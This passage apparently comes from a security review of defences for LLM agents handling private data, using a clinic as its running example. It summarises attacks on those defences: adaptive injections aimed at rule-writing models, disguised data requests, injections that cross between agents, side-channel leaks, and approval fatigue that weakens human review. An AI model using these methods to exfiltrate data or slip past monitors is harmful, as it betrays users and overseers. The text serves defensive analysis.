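The AgentDojo results above come from fixed sets of attacks, and trained defences looked equally strong on such sets until attackers adapted to them. Progent's developers tested it against adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent with a different model. Their attack targeted the model that updates Progent's rules, presenting the harmful action as a necessary part of the already approved task.

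| AgentDojo environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, whereas adaptive attacks did do better against the trained defences. But this attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. They used one attack template and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They tested only eight user tasks in each environment, and in the workspace environment the attacks failed even without a defence, so those tests can't show whether the defence works. They also build security tools of this kind, so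 they have an interest in the result.

Progent made agents much less useful in this test, whereas in its developers' tests they remained about as useful as before. Task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. A stronger model might write better rules, but this test is closer to what a clinic running a small model on its own computers would experience.

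*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks both where a call's data came from and whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. In a similarly small test, an adaptive search failed on all 30 targets outside the agent's authority. If the targets were a random sample, the search's true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. The tested configuration could also restore calls that one of the two checks had blocked, whereas PACE's full guarantee applies to a stricter configuration.

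Narisetty and colleagues mention a harder attack that they did not test, in which the attacker uses only calls that the rules already allow. At the clinic, the attacker might get the assistant to put the wrong facts into an email it has permission to send.

### Ordinary requests that defeat a consent check

An attacker can also ask for data without planting any instructions. In September 2026, Shim and colleagues showed that even a carefully written privacy prompt can perform badly against such requests. The prompt, which earlier researchers had developed through automated search, requires the agent to check who is asking, seek consent from the person the data describes, and wait for a reply from that person's own account.

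This procedure starts only if the model recognises that someone has requested information. Shim and colleagues designed three attacks that look like other work. In one, the attacker invites the agent to contribute its notes to a shared document. In another, the attacker asks it to tidy a list of true and false entries, and the entries it keeps reveal the truth. The third separates the request from the disclosure, for example by using email for one and a shared page for the other, so the agent does not connect them.

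The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, with agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The leakage rate is the share of sensitive items disclosed.

| Attack | Consent-checking prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier attacks | 1.9–3.0% | 0–0.3% |
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Tidying a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL, the researchers' own defence, enforces privacy rules outside the agent, so it does not rely on the agent to notice that privacy is at stake. The data's owner, or software that reads existing access lists, first registers the sensitive records and the people who may receive them. Code outside the conversation then tracks which records the agent reads and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. The code lets content through to trusted recipients and withholds it from blocked ones. For anyone else, a separate language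 model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns a single word, "safe" or "blocked". This check is a form of declassification, a controlled decision to release data that its label would otherwise hold back.

FLOWSEAL therefore still depends on a model, but that model does not see the attacker's conversation. To measure how much each part contributes, Shim and colleagues disabled it and repeated the shared-document attack.

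| Version of FLOWSEAL | Items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Content checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Content checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |

Interception achieves little if the checker is wrong, since leakage with a checker that approves everything was close to leakage with no interception. Code ensures that the check happens, but the quality of each decision depends on the model. The proof of confidentiality likewise excludes cases where the checker wrongly returns "safe".

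The complete FLOWSEAL system was almost as useful on ordinary tasks as the best of the five prompt-based defences, a simpler consent prompt. With that prompt, the agent completed 75.9% of ordinary tasks but leaked 31.8% of items in the shared-document attack. FLOWSEAL added about $0.017 to the cost of each run and took 37% longer than an undefended agent. In a small test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage in the list-tidying attack was zero with FLOWSEAL and 34.7% with another recent defence.

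However, the ordinary tasks did not require any private data. In tests of legitimate requests for sensitive records, where the owner was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the records to the intended recipient. Four prompt-based defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. FLOWSEAL's agents often failed to ask for consent. This result is at least as relevant to a clinic as the 72.4% figure, because a clinic has to share records every day.

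The threat model excludes prompt injection, compromised or poisoned tools, and side channels, such as network traffic from which an outsider could infer information. Shim and colleagues argue that other defences can handle injection and that newer models resist it better. They did not test an attacker who combines an injection with an ordinary request.

Shim and colleagues also criticise FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model, but in its published design a deterministic policy engine checks each tool call. If the reader labels are correct, FIDES should stop a private note from being written into a shared document, however innocent the request seems. Neither team tested this, because Costa and colleagues used injections and Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their comparison.

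### Injections that cross between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent. If the clinic divides its work among several, planted text can become trusted when one agent passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants and then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

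The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted data, and their programs did not change. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent. Under CaMeL, an agent treats its user's request as trusted, and the notification agent's user was the coordinator. Its planner therefore read the planted instruction as part of the task and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

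Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving planner sees only the instructions, while the data arrives as sealed variables that keep their labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. At a clinic, for example, the scheduling agent could tell the email agent to send "the attached text" to a named recipient, but it could not copy a stranger's words into the instruction.

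The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked cases for each model and arrangement. The table shows the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
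| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent already prevented nearly all the attacks, and every attack that still succeeded involved text passing between agents. These were standard attacks that were not designed to exploit that weakness, so the 0.2% success rate probably understates how often a deliberate attacker could succeed.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to handle planning in advance better, so the losses may continue to fall.

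Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies about who may read what, so the results show that planted text could not add new actions, but not that private data stayed with its permitted readers. Multi-CaMeL carries reader labels between agents, so it could enforce such policies. But it assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent has one superior, and the clinic's assistant and an insurer's agent would not be in such a hierarchy.

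### Wrong labels

A monitor can enforce only the labels it receives. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems usually treat the user's own words as trusted, even though a receptionist may paste a stranger's message into a request. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label untrusted data, the system will trust it. At the clinic, someone would have to decide how to label a patient's email that quotes a letter from another hospital, or a scanned form that three people have filled in.

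The system has to record who wrote each document in a label separate from the text. However closely it reads the text, a detector cannot tell a patient's request from an impostor's identical one, and *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves that any fixed rule that considers only the text has the same problem.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's own system uses these records directly. It allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. At the clinic, a patient could get the assistant to move their own appointment, which they have permission to do, but not to send out someone else's record. The guarantee depends on a complete record of influences, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many useful tasks the system would allow.

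### Leaks through the choice of action

Labels follow data that the agent copies or summarises, but they can miss information that an outsider infers from the agent's actions. Suppose the clinic's assistant books a longer appointment whenever a patient's record contains a mental health note. The booking request contains nothing from the note, but a recipient who knows about this pattern can guess that the note exists.

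FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, private data cannot affect the values an outsider observes. The data can still affect which sequence the agent follows, so an outsider may be able to infer private information from the agent's choice of calls. A stricter guarantee would prohibit almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything private, and Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive.

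CaMeL has the same difficulty. Narisetty and colleagues report that its creators demonstrated two working side channels against it. Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a CaMeL program runs, though it cannot add a branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a flaw in the interpreter that can leave a value marked as trusted after an untrusted condition has affected it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

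### Releasing data on purpose

Useful tasks often require exceptions to the labels. The orthopaedic clinic needs a summary of the patient's health, but any summary written from the full record inherits the record's restrictions. A person or a program has to decide that the summary is safe before it can be released.

One approach is to release only short answers in a fixed format, as FIDES can. Each answer reveals little, but twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the clinic would need to limit the number of answers as well as their length.

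Another approach is to compare outgoing text with the protected data. PACE searches for protected values and encoded copies of them, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. FLOWSEAL uses a language model that can recognise some paraphrases, though paraphrases are still the main kind of leak it misses. It also blocks some harmless messages that mention a record without revealing its contents. Shim and colleagues note that splitting a fact among several harmless-looking messages might defeat it too.

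The clinic could instead ask a member of staff to approve each release, provided its software showed the actual text and recipient.

### Writing policies and losing flexibility

Someone also has to turn the clinic's privacy rules into policies that software can apply. The table of who may learn what is a start, but it does not cover a new specialist, an emergency or a patient who withdraws consent. The monitor will approve a leak if the rules are too loose, but if they are too strict, staff will find the assistant useless and may switch the monitor off. A language model can save work by writing the rules, but they then need review.

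Planning before reading also limits a CaMeL program to the branches its planner anticipated. If an email reveals that the patient has changed insurers, an ordinary agent can look up the new company, but a CaMeL agent may have no step for doing so. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on legitimate tasks arose this way. In AgentDojo's banking environment, 43.8% of user tasks require the agent to see a tool's result before choosing the next action.

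The hardest tasks to protect are those in which outside text should cause an action, as when a patient emails to cancel an appointment. CaMeL and RTBAS can ask the user to approve such actions, but a receptionist who approves dozens of cancellations each morning may stop reading the requests. Narisetty and colleagues consider protecting these tasks the field's deepest unsolved problem, because nobody has yet worked out which of them a system can secure.

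## Limiting what agents and tools receive

A monitor outside the model has to check every message an agent sends after reading private data. The clinic can reduce this work by giving its assistant access to less private data. If a patient's mental health note never enters the context, and none of the assistant's tools can fetch it, even an attacker with full control of the model cannot get the note from the assistant.

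Used this way, data minimisation does not depend on anyone recognising an attack, so one restriction can protect against several threats. If the assistant never receives a note, it cannot leak it through a planted instruction, a backdoor, a misleading question from another company's agent or an ordinary mistake, and it cannot pass the note into a tool operator's records. However, malicious code on the clinic's computers can still open files that the assistant has never read, and an outsider may infer a missing fact from facts the assistant does share.

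### What to fetch, pass on and keep

The clinic can limit what the assistant fetches, what it passes to each tool or agent, and what it keeps afterwards. Limits on fetching protect the most, because data that the assistant never fetches can't be passed on or kept. PrivacyPeek found that agents often fetch more than they need. Limits on passing data protect against a tool's operator, but the data stays in the assistant's context, where an attacker might extract it through another channel. Limits on keeping data reduce what an attack can reach in a later session.

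For the patient with knee pain, the limits for the orthopaedic clinic's booking tool might look like this:

| Data | Fetch | Pass to the booking tool | Keep in the assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and phone number | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reason for the visit | Yes | Yes, in a few words | No |
| Preferred clinic and times | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health background | Only if the booking requires it | In outline | No |
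| Insurance number | No | No | No |
| Home address | No | No | No |
| Mental health note | No | No | No |

The confirmed appointment belongs in the patient's record, so the assistant does not need its own copy. To apply the "Fetch" column, the clinic needs a records tool that can return single fields. If the tool returns only whole records, the mental health note enters the assistant's context along with the phone number.

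### AirGapAgent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this approach by Google researchers, studied an assistant that answers an outsider's questions while doing a task such as booking a restaurant. The outsider can invent circumstances that make sharing a private detail seem appropriate, an attack the paper calls context hijacking. The outsider knows how the assistant works and which fields the user's profile contains, but cannot change the user's task.

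AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. A minimiser, M, reads the task t and all the user's data U, and selects the data the task requires:

U_min = M(t, U)

The other model talks to the outsider and receives only U_min. The outsider's questions never reach the minimiser, so they cannot influence its selection. Even a completely successful attack can extract only what the minimiser selected.

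The researchers tested the design on 20 invented user profiles with multiple-choice questions. The table covers 20 profile fields and six tasks. "Protected" is the share of inappropriate questions for which the agent kept the data private, and "answered" is the share of appropriate questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Protected under attack: ordinary agent / AirGapAgent | Answered without an attack: ordinary agent / AirGapAgent |
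|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% / 96.7% | 98.9% / 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% / 92.0% | 74.1% / 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% / 86.8% | 79.6% / 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% / 90.9% | 87.1% / 83.2% |

These models are very old, but the protection comes mainly from separating the two models rather than from either one's resistance to attack. Gemini Ultra's results may look slightly too good because it also generated the labels for what was appropriate to share.

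Across all 26 fields and eight tasks, protection under attack was 93.2% for multiple-choice questions and 84.2% for open-ended ones. Some of this difference comes from scoring rather than leakage, because the open-ended test gave credit only for an explicit refusal. For example, the minimiser always withheld information about pets, yet the agent scored only 30% on that field. The agent had no pet information to reveal, so it must have lost points for guessing or for not refusing outright.

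A more serious weakness is that the minimiser needs a clear description of the task. When it was given only the general area, such as health, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even though the outsider asked questions without any manipulation. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) lists vague requests among three common causes of over-sharing by agents that operate applications directly. In its tests, 12 of 15 agents leaked data in more than half of the scenarios.

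### When a need appears during the task

Even a clear request may leave out information the task requires. Suppose the orthopaedic clinic replies to the booking by asking whether the patient takes blood thinners, because the doctor may want to give an injection. The receptionist's request did not mention medication, so the assistant did not retrieve that information. The clinic's question could be legitimate or an attempt to collect more than the referral needs.

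In such cases, AirGapAgent refers the question to the user, who can approve releasing one more field. At the clinic, a receptionist could approve a yes-or-no answer about blood thinners without giving the assistant the patient's whole medication list. Staff will have to answer such questions more often if the original selection is stricter.

### ToolMinimize

ToolMinimize, which Li and Xu presented in August 2026, limits what an agent passes on. It is meant to protect against the semi-honest tool operators described earlier and against people who observe network traffic. Li and Xu exclude prompt injection, so their results do not show whether ToolMinimize would stop an attacker who controls what the agent does.

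The software intercepts each tool call and processes it in four steps:

1. **Classify.** It searches the arguments for ten categories of private data, including indirect clues such as the name of a cancer hospital.
2. **Score.** It calculates a privacy cost for the call.
3. **Analyse.** It uses the tool's published list of fields, along with rules for common types of tool, to decide which data the tool needs.
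4. **Rewrite.** It deletes unnecessary data, makes it less precise, shortens it or replaces it with a placeholder.

The privacy cost is a sum over the private items in the call:

Privacy cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company without a contract. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it does not. In Li and Xu's example of a weather search near a cancer centre, the centre's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After ToolMinimize replaces all three with the city, the total falls to zero. Progent's rules can block this call but cannot rewrite it.

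On 307 calls from three older models, ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. This measure counts only data that the classifier finds, and the classifier's default version found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The reduction in actual exposure could therefore be much smaller.

The default version also treats the whole email body as necessary, so it removes nothing from it. Adding an optional check by a language model of each private item raised the reduction to between 85.1% and 95.6% but added about 0.8 seconds per call. The clinic would probably need this check because agents often leak private facts in free text.

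All the rewritten calls were valid, but some lacked information the tool needed. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 produced equivalent results. The other four were map tasks in which ToolMinimize removed a necessary address. On 50 scenarios modelled on another benchmark, only 60% of the rewritten calls were both valid and complete.

### The Rule of Two

The clinic can also restrict which capabilities the assistant has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data, and communicating externally or changing state. These are Willison's conditions for data theft, with changing state added to the third. If a task requires all three in one session, the rule requires a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

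The clinic has three ways to follow the rule:

| What the clinic restricts | What the assistant can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Use patient records and send messages | Staff must handle mail from strangers |
| Private data | Read any mail and reply to it | The assistant can answer only general questions |
| Outgoing messages and changes | Read any mail and use patient records | Staff must approve messages to unfamiliar recipients and changes to appointments |

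An agent can sometimes switch between these arrangements during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Text from the internet may still mislead it, but it can no longer send out what it reads in those systems.

Willison praised much of Meta's rule in an addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but objected to one of the pairs it permits. An agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without private data, for example by posting false reviews. A bigger gap for privacy is that the rule does not cover ordinary over-sharing. An assistant that reads only trusted mail satisfies the rule but can still attach a whole patient record to a referral. Meta presents the rule as a way to supplement, not replace, the practice of giving software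 only the access it needs.

### Human approval

Supervision works only if users can see what the agent is about to do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask "Allow this action?" without context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain enough.

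OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. At the clinic, a prompt showing the email's recipient, its full text and the records it draws on would be better than one that read only "Send email?"

#### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the approved actions are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

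Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, but the company has an interest in this comparison because the reviewer is its own product. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because none of their own projects were at risk. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they also clicked through familiar prompts at work and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A small preliminary study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often do not notice when their oversight lapses.

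In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones, but 12 of them let the assistant read bank transactions it did not need, and the same number let it read private messages.

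Other participants in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. They blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions when prompted.

The blocking rate for individual approval was much higher in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. The tasks differed in many ways, but seeing few prompts, written in plain language, may have helped Yan's participants. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users could therefore decide more carefully when approving a plan, although a plan to "send the referral" does not show what the referral will contain.

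#### Leaks that a careful reviewer may miss

A reviewer can read every word of a message and still approve a leak. For example, writing in a referral that the patient "may be anxious during examinations" could disclose the substance of the mental health note without mentioning it, and a receptionist who has not read the note has no reason to object.

Leaks split across several messages are even harder to catch, because a reviewer would need to know what the recipient had already learned. This is especially difficult if different staff approve each message. OpenAI also points out that whether a reviewer approves or refuses an outgoing message, sensitive data the agent has already read could still leave by another permitted route.

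### The case for broad access

The main objection to these limits is that useful assistants need broad access. Over a week, the assistant may need almost every field in the clinic's records to handle referrals, claims and cancellations. If it has to ask for access to each field, staff may give it access to everything just to get their work done.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding agent that has to summarise the open issues in one software project. The agent needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. A narrower token would be safer, but it could prevent the agent from doing the user's next task, which might be to fix the code.

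An assistant that needs many kinds of data over a week seldom needs them all at once, so the clinic can change the assistant's access from task to task. The objection is strongest if the clinic must choose one set of permissions for all tasks.

#### Temporary permissions

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. If the task needs more access, the agent should pause and request it. The clinic could give its assistant access to one patient's insurance number while the assistant files a claim, then withdraw the access.

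Parkinson and colleagues propose making extra access increasingly expensive for the agent. Each permission is a lease that expires, and the agent pays for it from a limited budget. The price rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination, such as all three properties in the Rule of Two. If φ is the share of those properties that the session has or would acquire, the price multiplier is:

Multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ)

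The multiplier is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. For all three it would be infinite, and the software refuses the request. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works.

Data an agent has read stays in its context after its permission to read that data expires. The design therefore treats a session that has read private data as still having it until the software discards the context, even if the agent can no longer open the records.

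#### Separate sessions and agents

The clinic could sort mail from strangers in one session and work with patient records in another. This protects the records only if nothing harmful passes between the sessions. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested malicious skills that worked together through files saved from one session to the next. The attacks succeeded in 46.7% to 77.4% of cases, depending on the model.

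Old sessions can also keep their permissions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that new sessions in Claude Cowork started without earlier file permissions, but that reopening an old session restored its access. The clinic would have to delete finished sessions as well as start new ones.

Using a separate agent for each task makes the division more permanent. One agent could read the clinic's email without access to patient records, and fill in a short form with a patient number, a requested action and a date. A second agent could use the form to update the appointment without reading the email. Software would have to enforce the form's fields, because agents tend to pass on far more background than other agents need. An impostor could still request a cancellation, so the clinic would also need to verify the sender. A form this short would suit routine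 bookings, but not a patient's letter about new symptoms, because it might leave out details a doctor needs.
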